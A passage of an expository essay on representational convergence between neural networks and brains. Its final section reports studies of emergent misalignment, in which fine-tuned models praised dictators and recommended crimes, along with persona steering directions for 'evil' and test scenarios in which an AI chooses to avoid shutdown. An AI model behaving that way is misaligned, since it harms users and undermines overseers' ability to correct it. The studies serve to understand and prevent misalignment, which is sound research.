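A *contrastive learner* receives pairs of observations and learns to tell real pairs, which occurred close together, from random ones. Let $q$ be the share of real pairs in training. The best possible score for a pair is the logarithm of the odds that it is real:

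$$g(a,b) = \log\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)P(b)} = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The first term on the right is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if they are independent and negative if they occur together less often. The second term is the same for every pair, so we can call it $c$.

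In the learners considered here, the score is the dot product of two representations, which is large when their arrows are long and point the same way. A perfectly trained network $f$ therefore satisfies

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + c.$$

The table of these dot products for all pairs is the network's *kernel*. It determines the arrangement of the representations but not their orientation, because rotating all of them together leaves every dot product unchanged.

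Now suppose that one network learns from images $x$ and another from words $y$, and that each event $z$ has exactly one image and one word, which it shares with no other event. Translating events into images or words then only relabels them, so all the probabilities stay the same, and

$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)\rangle - c_X = \mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)\rangle - c_Y.$$

The two networks have the same kernel up to a constant, even though neither has encountered the other's data.

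### What fails without the assumptions

The one-to-one match between events and observations matters most, because it means that each kind of data preserves all the information about the world. Without that match, data can lose information. If a language has a single word for wolves and dogs, for example, the word does not show which animal was observed.

| | Probability | Probability with snow | Expected by chance | PMI with snow |
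|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 1.39 |
| Dog | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| One word for both | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.47 |

The image network associates wolves, but not dogs, with snow. The language network has a single, intermediate association with snow for both animals because speakers chose to use one word for them, and no amount of training on that word can separate the two.

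Real images and texts each contain information that the other lacks. Huh and colleagues point out that a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no picture straightforwardly expresses a belief in free speech. For such cases, they suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the information shared by the inputs and the capacity of each network limit how closely two networks can agree. As a first test, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. The longer the description, the better its representation matched that of the image.

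The proof also assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a world whose PMI values can be written as dot products. Huh and colleagues use a strict condition to guarantee the last of these. Different events must occur together no more often than chance, and at nearly uniform rates, which rules out a world where wolves appear with snow more often than chance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so PMI values may still be expressible as dot products in a world that doesn't meet it.

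In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studied a different idealisation, the *transducer*, which is a mathematical world model with hidden states that gives the probability of each outcome for any sequence of actions. In general, two transducers can make the same predictions even though neither maps onto the other, even approximately. Cifuentes proved that a common minimal structure does exist for two kinds of transducer, those whose hidden states form a vector space and those in which the current state, action and outcome together determine the next state. Within each kind, this structure survives small differences in prediction. The results support convergence only if trained networks contain world models of these kinds.

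Huh and colleagues tested their idea on colours by counting how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs. They computed each pair's PMI and used it to arrange the colours. The layout roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour differences, and so did the layouts of 20 colour words in two language models. Since pixels alone gave a similar layout, the language models may have learned something about colours and not just about how people talk about them. But the photographs were not independent of people, who took them with cameras built for human eyes.

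### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between models. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other. But 47 of the models were small networks trained on a variety of realistic and synthetic image sets. Some of the weak models may have disagreed because they had learned from synthetic images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competence.

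The second experiment gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave 11 language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that matched a leading vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The best score was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that a caption and its image shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 of ten, so the agreement was far above chance. However, Huh and colleagues chose the best-matching pair of layers for each comparison, which raises the score somewhat. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised three of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine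 that he thinks they are wrong. He noted that Wikipedia captions are designed to contain much the same information as their images, unlike most of what we see and read.

The trend also depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that, after correction, only local neighbourhoods converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) still finds growing agreement at larger scales, though less under stricter measures.

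In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why networks might agree on neighbours but not on distances. They treat each representation as a sum of attributes, such as "animal" or "lives in packs", plus noise. An object has the same attributes in every network, but the weight of each attribute depends on the network's design and training. A wolf and a dog share so many attributes that they will be close together in any good network, although the exact distance between them can vary. The noise should shrink as a network encounters more examples, and language models did agree more about common English words than about rare ones. But word frequency reflects what people write about, so even in this account human interests affect where networks agree.

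Captions and photographs also both pass on human attention, so agreement between vision and language models need not come from the world alone.

### Comparisons with human brains

Huh and colleagues expect brains to converge in the same way, since brains and networks both have to extract structure from images, sounds and text. Shen, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) on 630 models (594 for images and 36 for language). They used CKA to compare each model's layers with 180 regions of the cortex, based on brain scans of four people who had viewed thousands of photographs. The language models received a written caption of each photograph.

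More capable models had more brain-like representations. The correlation between a model's performance and its brain score was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Larger models tend to perform better, so size could have explained these correlations. Controlling for size reduced them to 0.54 and 0.31, according to the slides for the 2026 conference version, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*.

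Brain-likeness also appeared early in training. In vision models, it reached about 85% of its maximum a fifth of the way through training, before most of the gain in accuracy. Shen and colleagues used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one quantity help to forecast another. Past brain-likeness helped to forecast performance in nine of ten cases, while past performance helped to forecast brain-likeness in three. The 2025 paper suggested that brain-like representations may be a necessary stepping stone to high performance. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* more cautiously calls them an early-emerging correlate of learning. Some details fit steady convergence less well. In the middle layers of language models, brain-likeness rose during the first tenth of training and then declined somewhat. Models also clustered by architecture when Shen and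 colleagues grouped them by their patterns of similarity to the brain.

Shen and colleagues interpret the correlation as convergent evolution. Inheritance would produce the same correlation, because better language models have usually extracted more from human text, and these models were processing human descriptions of the photographs. The study did not compare models trained with and without human data, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations.

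Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked which parts of a network's representation are brain-like. They split the activity of several dozen vision networks into more than 200,000 independent dimensions. Some networks differed only in their random starting weights, others in architecture or training task. For each dimension, Chen and Bonner measured how well it could be predicted from the other networks, which they called its universality, and from the brain activity of eight people.

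Most dimensions were unique to one network and had little in common with the brain. A few were shared by nearly all the networks, and these were by far the most brain-like. The correlation between universality and brain similarity was between 0.61 and 0.68 in the three groups of trained networks. Shared dimensions also tend to account for more of a network's activity, and controlling for this lowered the correlation to between 0.29 and 0.40. Dimensions that were brain-like but confined to particular designs were rare, though they should have been common if human resemblance depended on a special architecture or task.

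When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each network, its RSA score against the brain rose slightly. The shared dimensions of the later layers grouped images by meaning, with clusters for people, animals, food and sports. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these mainly captured brightness and were much less brain-like, so learning must have produced the others. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, called the result some of the strongest evidence yet for the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that very different minds will settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

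The result is good evidence that architecture and training task matter less than one might expect. It is weaker evidence that networks converge on the structure of the world, because the networks within each group had learned from the same kind of natural photographs, and universality is always relative to the networks compared. Chen and Bonner give the example that networks all trained to count red pixels would share a useless feature. In a preliminary analysis, networks trained on different collections of photographs, such as faces or places, still shared brain-like dimensions, but people had assembled all of those collections. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this kind of agreement to conditions the systems share.

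### What the view predicts

If networks converge on the structure of the world, their representations should become more alike as they become more capable. Some evidence from outside everyday images and text supports this. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven separately trained models of materials organised chemistry in the same periodic pattern. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter* describes agreement between models that take text and models that take three-dimensional coordinates as input. The better a model did its task, the closer its representations were to those of the best model.

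*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that neither a model's size nor its performance explained how many dimensions it shared with other models, and neither did its architecture, training data or training task. The study reduced each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. People could interpret nearly all of the most widely shared dimensions, most of which captured concepts such as animals or food, but could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones. Models with more shared dimensions also better predicted human similarity judgements and the activity of a monkey's visual cortex. The shared dimensions fit universality well, but the missing effect of size and performance counts against the pressures proposed to drive convergence, at least among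 vision models that are already competent.

The view predicts that networks will resemble people only as far as human representations reflect the world accurately. Where people are wrong, or make distinctions that matter only to them, a more capable network should eventually become less like them. Rising similarity between networks and brains therefore supports the view only up to human levels of ability. Beyond that, networks should continue to grow more like one another but not necessarily more like people.

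On this view, networks should also converge without human data. A network trained on footage from unattended cameras or on physical measurements should develop many of the same distinctions as one trained on captions, provided that its data are rich enough and its tasks varied enough. Huh and colleagues exclude specialised systems from this claim, since a program that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane. Studying networks trained without human data is the most direct way to test the prediction.

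### Agreement about facts and agreement about goals

Two systems could converge completely on a model of the world and still have different preferences. The kernel in Huh and colleagues' proof depends only on which events occur together, not on whether one event is better than another. Cifuentes's transducers likewise consist of states, actions, outcomes and probabilities, with no ranking of the outcomes.

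In decision theory, a standard way to value an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after that action and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values the outcome. Convergence on the structure of the world concerns $P$. Suppose that a sheep farmer and a conservationist both believe that removing a fence would give a wolf pack an 80% chance of growing. They could share every other belief about wolves too, and the farmer would still keep the fence while the conservationist removed it. More evidence about wolves would not settle their disagreement, because it isn't about wolves.

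Human goals are facts about the world, so a capable network should come to represent them. To predict what the farmer will do, it has to represent what the farmer wants. But a network can represent a want without acting on it, just as the conservationist can understand the farmer perfectly and still remove the fence. Someone who believes in objective moral facts could argue that capable networks will discover those too, but they would need a further argument to show that a system that knows what is right will do it.

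Facts and goals are not entirely separate in practice. An agent's goals affect which distinctions are worth representing, which is consistent with Bangachev and colleagues' account, where the weight of each attribute depends on the training objective. Shared concepts could also make it easier to give a network a goal. If its concept of injury matches ours, an instruction to avoid injuring people will refer to the right events. Whether the network follows the instruction depends on how training has shaped its behaviour, which the Platonic representation hypothesis does not cover.

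## The view that the resemblance comes from shared human-centred conditions

Most networks that researchers have compared with human brains learned from photographs or text that people produced, on tasks that people chose. These networks may resemble people because they developed under similar conditions, and a network that developed under very different conditions might not. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, by Victoria Bosch, Rowan Sommers, Adrien Doerig and Tim Kietzmann, presents this view as an alternative to universality.

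### Umwelten and partial alignment

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) thought that each creature lives in its own world, which he called its *Umwelt*. Feiten's *Jakob von Uexküll’s Concept of Umwelt* (2022) explains that this world depends on the creature's species, body, behaviour and environment. The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* describes the Umwelt as a self-centred map of the things an animal can detect and cares about. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but excludes red.

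Uexküll used *Umwelt* to mean a world of subjective experience. Bosch and colleagues also apply the term to networks, whose Umwelt depends on their architecture, training data and learning objective. Their hypothesis therefore does not require a network to experience anything. According to the hypothesis, a system's representations depend on the conditions under which it develops. For an animal, these include its surroundings, senses, ways of acting, goals and energy supply. Systems align where their conditions overlap, which should lead to *partial alignment*, in which some systems share some representations.

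There is not necessarily a single best representation, because the conditions often conflict and the best compromise varies. Sharp vision helps some hunters, but it is slow and uses a lot of energy. Human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, and processing the whole scene at that sharpness would require a brain about ten times larger. An animal escaping a predator may do better with a coarse image that it can process quickly. Likewise, a network that distinguishes dog breeds needs different features from one that detects tumours, and neither network is a worse model of the world.

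Some representations could still be universal. Vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so perhaps all animals represent obstacles in some form. Bosch and colleagues would explain this as an overlap between Umwelten, without assuming a general tendency towards one best model of the world.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give a philosophical reason to doubt that agreement between networks could establish such a tendency. They start from a problem raised by Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the same brain activity as a dog, correlation alone cannot explain why that activity represents dogs and not "dogs or badly lit horses". The answer may depend on how the rest of the system uses the activity, which similarity scores do not measure. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence for convergence is compatible with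 the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

### The argument against universality

Bosch and colleagues argue in three steps:

1. Representations differ systematically between species, between individuals, and between people and networks.
2. Universality treats such differences as noise or incomplete learning.
3. Partial alignment therefore explains the evidence better, because it allows for both agreement and useful differences.

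The differences are clearest between species. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while people have three. Bogong moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass, and migratory birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. These differences are adaptations, but many of them affect what information reaches the brain. Huh and colleagues accept that two systems can align only as far as their inputs share information, so the mantis shrimp is not a counterexample to their more careful version of the Platonic hypothesis. Comparing species with similar senses but different needs would be a better test.

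Experience also produces differences between people. Learning to read creates a specialised region in the visual cortex, and so can a childhood spent playing Pokémon. However, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that people share many visual dimensions despite differences in brain anatomy and experience. The study first aligned the participants' brain activity mathematically. This result is compatible with both views, since people have similar bodies and live in similar surroundings.

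The evidence from networks is mixed. Many image classifiers differ systematically from people by relying on texture where people rely on shape. But Bosch and colleagues also count differences between networks with different random starting weights, and these differences are hard to describe as adaptations to anything. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions specific to one vision model contributed about as much to its similarity structure as widely shared dimensions did, although people could not make sense of most of the model-specific ones.

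### Vision and language models as overlapping Umwelten

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of systematic differences. It re-examines the finding that vision and language models agree on the nearest neighbours of captioned images. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so two models may have chosen the same neighbour because the collection contained nothing closer. With millions of pairs, a vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

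For one pairing of a vision model with a language model, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two had in common fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. The overlap was far more stable between two vision models or two language models. Agreement between vision and language models also persisted when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but arrange much of the detail differently.

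Koepke and colleagues tested whether the detail was noise by reducing the representations to their strongest directions of variation and then adding the weaker ones back. The RSA score between vision and language peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as more were added. Over the same range, each reduced representation grew more similar to the full representation of its own model. Different language models also produced very similar fine orderings of captions within a category. The weaker directions therefore carry structure that models of one kind share with each other but not with models of the other kind.

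Missing information explains part of the gap, since a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Longer captions improved agreement, but it stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, while still well below the agreement between two vision models. Even a 500-word caption leaves out much of the photograph, so the test does not completely separate missing information from different organisation. Vision and language models also share some detail within a single category, where their agreement reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models.

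### Whether universality treats differences as noise

This criticism applies to the Anna Karenina scenario, in which successful systems are alike and the rest fail in their own ways. It is less fair to some researchers that Bosch and colleagues cite. Chen and Bonner state that their results do not rule out meaningful differences between networks, and that many dimensions are shared only to an intermediate degree. Huh and colleagues exclude specialised systems from their claim, so a universalist can accept that a tumour detector and a dog-breed classifier differ for good reasons and still expect general-purpose systems to converge.

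### Whether partial alignment explains the record better

If shared conditions cause alignment, changing how much they overlap should change how similar the representations are. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this on small networks. In one experiment, two networks learned from the same images of coloured shapes and digits, but their labels could differ. For example, one network might name the shape and the other the digit, or both might name the shape, digit and colour. The more the labels had in common, the more similar the representations were. In other experiments, sharing more of the training examples also raised similarity, with a few exceptions. Overlap in both task and data had the closest statistical relationship with similarity, though this comparison covers different datasets and models.

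Giving a network human priorities can also affect how closely it aligns with the brain. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* gave a network a human-like bias towards animals. The network's representations correlated at 0.18 with activity in a high-level visual region in 16 people, compared with 0.11 for a network biased towards objects and 0.08 for a standard one. All three correlations are low, but the differences were statistically reliable.

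Two further results from Mahner and colleagues fit partial alignment. Networks trained on a single narrow task, such as removing noise from images, shared few dimensions with the other models, while those trained to classify objects or scenes shared the most. Eight of nine models also became more like the rest of the collection after further training to match human similarity judgements. Mahner and colleagues take this as a sign that shared dimensions reflect structure that biological vision also captures. It would be equally expected if the collection were a cluster with human-like representations near its centre.

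None of these results rules out a universal optimum, because universality also predicts that shared tasks increase similarity. The Umwelt hypothesis can accommodate almost any result, because researchers can look for an overlap in conditions when two systems agree and a mismatch when they differ. For example, photoreceptors evolved several times independently, and Bosch and colleagues explain this by an overlap "on a deeper structural level". To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure the overlap first and then predict the alignment from it.

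### Whether the differences shrink with scale

A universalist can reply that today's systems differ because they are too limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems can each represent only two of an animal's properties. For a system that has to avoid predators, distance is worth 5 points, species 4 and coat colour 1. For a system that judges dog shows, coat colour is worth 5, species 4 and distance 1. The first system would represent distance and species, and the second would represent coat colour and species. With room for a third property, both would represent all three.

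Bosch and colleagues doubt that this would happen in general, because capacity is only one of the conditions. A bee with a larger brain and more experience would still have a bee's eyes, body and needs. They accept that an enormous network might contain every Umwelt at once, but it would need a way to select the relevant information for each situation, and only parts of it would resemble any particular animal.

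Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the alignment of vision networks with primates has levelled off, and in some cases declined, as the networks reached or exceeded human accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that better networks always become more human-like, but universality could still hold, since networks could be converging on a representation more accurate than ours.

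The comparison between vision and language is more relevant, because it does not use human representations as the standard. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. When they measured ability by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the stronger recent models did not continue the earlier rise in alignment with vision, though the rise partly continued when they used common-sense completion or text prediction instead. Since they compared the language models with a fixed family of vision models, the two kinds could still converge further if both improved.

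### The sampling problem

The agreement between networks and people might be universal, or it might be limited to one cluster in a much larger space of possible systems. Bosch and colleagues point out that the usual comparisons cannot distinguish these possibilities, because researchers have sampled mostly from one region of that space. The images show human environments from a human point of view, the categories are ones that people have named, and the common network designs borrow ideas from brains, such as processing in a hierarchy of stages.

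By the law of likelihood, a result favours whichever view makes it more probable. Both views predict that a network trained on people's photographs will resemble human vision. If the probability of that result is 0.9 under each view, the ratio is 1 and the result favours neither, so more evidence of the same kind helps little. If researchers trained a network on bat echoes instead, the probability that it would share most human dimensions might be 0.8 under universality and 0.2 under the Umwelt hypothesis. Agreement would then favour universality by a factor of 4, and disagreement would favour the Umwelt hypothesis by the same factor. These numbers are invented, but they show why one such network could be more informative than a hundred trained on people's photographs.

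Checks within the usual sample of models cannot show whether a result would hold for kinds of model that the sample lacks. Mahner and colleagues obtained nearly the same ranking of models by shared dimensions when they used random subsets of only 32 models, which shows that the ranking does not depend on a few models. They acknowledge that their collection favours systems suited to tasks that people find useful. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

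There is some evidence of convergence outside human-centred conditions. Imperial College London describes seven materials models that did not learn from photographs but all organised chemistry in the same way. However, these models also share a task, since they all model how atoms interact. Their agreement also does not explain why other networks resemble people.

### Photographs as a mixed case

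The Umwelt hypothesis is a form of convergence as defined here, since it attributes the resemblance to similar tasks, inputs and limits. But people set many of those conditions, and some of them, such as labels, pass human traits directly to the network. Unlabelled photographs are the borderline case, because people choose the subjects, but the light, fur and shadows in them are features of the physical world.

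A simple formula separates the two contributions. Let $P_{\text{world}}(x)$ be the probability of a scene $x$ in the world, and $s(x)$ the chance that somebody photographs it and the picture enters the training data. Then

$$P_{\text{photo}}(x) \propto s(x)\,P_{\text{world}}(x).$$

If $s$ depends only on the subject, people determine how many wolves the network encounters, but the pictures of wolves are a fair sample of how wolves look. If $s$ also depends on the background, human taste changes the statistics within the category. Suppose that 20% of wolf scenes contain snow and that people are three times as likely to photograph those. The share of snowy pictures is then

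$$\frac{0.2\times 3}{0.2\times 3+0.8\times 1}\approx 0.43.$$

The network would learn too strong a link between wolves and snow. Under the counterfactual test, that excess depends on people, while the network's representation of fur does not. Even so, the network has learned the association, not the photographers' liking for snowy pictures. Many people also know wolves mainly from photographs and may have formed the same association. If so, they and the network resemble each other because they learned from the same skewed sample.

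Real collections show similar effects. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* notes that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tends to show objects centred and at close range. The human visual cortex has extensive areas devoted to bodies, but a network in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* developed very few units selective for them. The study suggests that ImageNet may contain too few body poses and social interactions. If so, the selection of photographs can reduce the resemblance as well as increase it.

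### The experiments that could decide

Bosch and colleagues want researchers to look for the boundaries of the human cluster by training networks under conditions much further from ours. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* made a start by varying the type of images separately from model size and amount of training. Their proposals include:

- **Other data and senses:** image collections without a photographer's bias, and neglected senses such as smell and echolocation.
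- **Other species:** comparisons that ask which networks cluster with mice, which with people, and how far the two clusters overlap.
- **Other designs and goals:** networks with feedback connections, brain-like limits on wiring and energy, or bodies to control, and objectives beyond recognising objects.
- **Other measurements:** brain recordings from people who move their eyes, remember and learn, since most large datasets record people passively viewing, listening or reading.

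These experiments need items that both systems can sense. A network that takes echoes as input and a person who looks at photographs could be compared on solid objects, for instance, but not on colours. Universality predicts that their representations of those objects will become more alike as the network improves, even if its training data and goals have little in common with a person's. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that agreement will level off at a point set by how much their conditions overlap.

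## The view that networks inherit human traits from human data

A language model learns from a record of human behaviour, because people choose every word of a text. Photographs record less of that behaviour, since people choose what to photograph but light and physics determine most of the detail. A language model may therefore come to resemble people because it has to model them. On this view the resemblance is inherited, so text by different writers would have produced a different network.

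### Why predicting text requires a model of its writers

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next word of a text from the words before it, and that word depends on the writer as well as the subject. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what each character knows and wants, and what kind of story the author is telling.

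In general, if $a$ stands for a kind of author, the best prediction is

$$P(\text{next word}\mid\text{text}) = \sum_a P(a\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{next word}\mid a,\text{text}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all restaurant reviewers are harsh and half are kind. Harsh reviewers choose a negative adjective 90% of the time and kind ones 10%. A network that ignores the reviewer gives every adjective a 50% chance of being negative, and its average error is 1 bit per adjective. A network that tracks the reviewer can infer from one negative adjective that the reviewer is harsh with probability 0.9, so the next adjective is negative with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. Its average error on that second adjective is 0.68 bits, and the error approaches 0.47 bits as later adjectives make it clearer whether the reviewer is harsh or kind. Training reduces error, so it pushes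 the network towards representing the reviewer's harshness or kindness. The same argument applies to a writer's knowledge, mood, politics and aims.

A network can predict some text from simple word statistics. It could learn that "overpriced" often follows "stale" without representing the reviewer. But memorised pairings fail on new combinations. A harsh restaurant critic who turns to opera will probably still be harsh, and a network that represents harshness can predict this even if it has never processed a harsh opera review.

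A network can represent a trait without acting on it. To explain why an AI assistant would behave like a person, the argument needs the further premise that the network uses its model of a person to produce its own behaviour.

### The persona selection model

This second step comes from the *persona selection model* (PSM) of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They do not claim to have originated the idea, which other writers had discussed since at least 2022.

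According to PSM, pretraining produces a network that can simulate many *personas*, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Developers then give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and it writes the Assistant's lines as it would write those of a character in a story. At this point the Assistant could still be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training narrows the range, because each training example, a request $x$ with a reply $y$, is evidence about who the Assistant is. If $h$ is a hypothesis about its character, then

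$$P(h\mid x,y)\;\propto\; P(h)\,P(y\mid x,h).$$

Post-training on a reply makes characters who would probably have given it more likely, and other characters less likely. It also refines the Assistant character and can teach it skills that no persona in the data had, such as the syntax for operating a particular program. One predicts what the finished system will do by asking what the Assistant would do. Some uncertainty about the Assistant's character remains, so a conversation can still change how it behaves.

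Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse personas because that is easier than building an agent from scratch. They compare this to how evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes. The comparison suits post-training because the finished network descends from the pretrained one through gradual changes to the same weights. It does not extend to pretraining, in which people pass on only text to the network.

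### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

The best-known evidence for PSM is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they trained language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

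PSM explains both results by what the code implies about its author. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Assistant's character | Before training | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 23% | 63% |

A malicious Assistant would also be hostile on other subjects, so the hostility spreads. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so the percentages don't change. Developers can use this to prevent the spread through a technique called *inoculation prompting*.

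One critic objected online that PSM could have explained the opposite result just as well. The critic argued that most insecure code comes from badly trained programmers, so a model that learned to write it should become careless, not evil. The table is a partial answer, because one example makes malice much more likely, even though carelessness is still the better explanation. The training examples also look more deliberate than ordinary mistakes. By one estimate, about a sixth of them give every user of a computer full access to a file when nobody asked for this.

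But the critic is right that PSM makes no precise prediction here. Nobody knows what percentages a real network starts from, and strict updating on 6,000 such examples would leave almost no chance of a careful Assistant, yet the actual models answered most questions acceptably. A related experiment is harder to dismiss. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. Few people use such names today, so they are good evidence that a text is old.

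### Whether the personas come from pretraining

AI assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. Asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues also mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such statements, so the statements probably come from human text. But they do not show that the network has anything like a human self-image. The phrase "our ancestors" is common in explanations of why people like sugar, so a network that only mimics text would repeat it too.

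Internal features are better evidence for this view. Marks and colleagues report that a feature for inner conflict is active both when Claude 3 Sonnet faces an ethical dilemma and when it processes a story about a character who faces one. Features for panic and other emotions are reused in the same way. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained network also usually work on its post-trained version. But features left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

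*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 saved stages from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, to find out when such features form. At each stage, the model was prompted to write as a character with a given trait and as one with the opposite trait. The difference in the model's activity between the two cases gave a direction for that trait. The direction for "evil" could steer the model after 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early stages were only loosely similar to the final ones (a cosine of about 0.3), but they still steered the finished assistant. The direction for humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

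Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment depends on structure of this kind. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open assistant, processed the same replies twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in activity reflected the described speaker. Blocking the directions of this difference while the model was trained on a narrow harmful behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the blocking also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf took the directions from a model that had already gone through post-training, so the experiment does not show that they came from pretraining.

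Nadaf also failed to reproduce the reversal in the model's answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. A small difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first adjustment to the weights. At least in a model of this size, the prompt does not reliably prevent misalignment from spreading.

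Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the human writing behind the misaligned personas. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17–35% of their answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to bypass a model's restrictions, and weakened those for refusal and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model raised its share of misaligned answers to 62%. In a sample of a million web documents, the ones that most activated the harmful features were often about villains, domination and abuse, though the sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject.

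Training on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on questions and answers that another language model wrote, using the same documents as inspiration, produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers with far less incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% under the same conditions. Vetter and colleagues suggest that this kind of training links an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than teaching a new one. That would fit PSM, but the stronger results may also have come from the question-and-answer format or the wording of the AI-written text. The million documents were a stand-in for the models' real training data, which are not public, so the search shows only what kind of writing activates the features.

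### Changing what the network learns from

None of these studies changed the human data in pretraining, but *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did. They trained networks with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They presented each network with scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. Some questions matched scenarios in the documents added to the training data, and others covered topics those documents left out.

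| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

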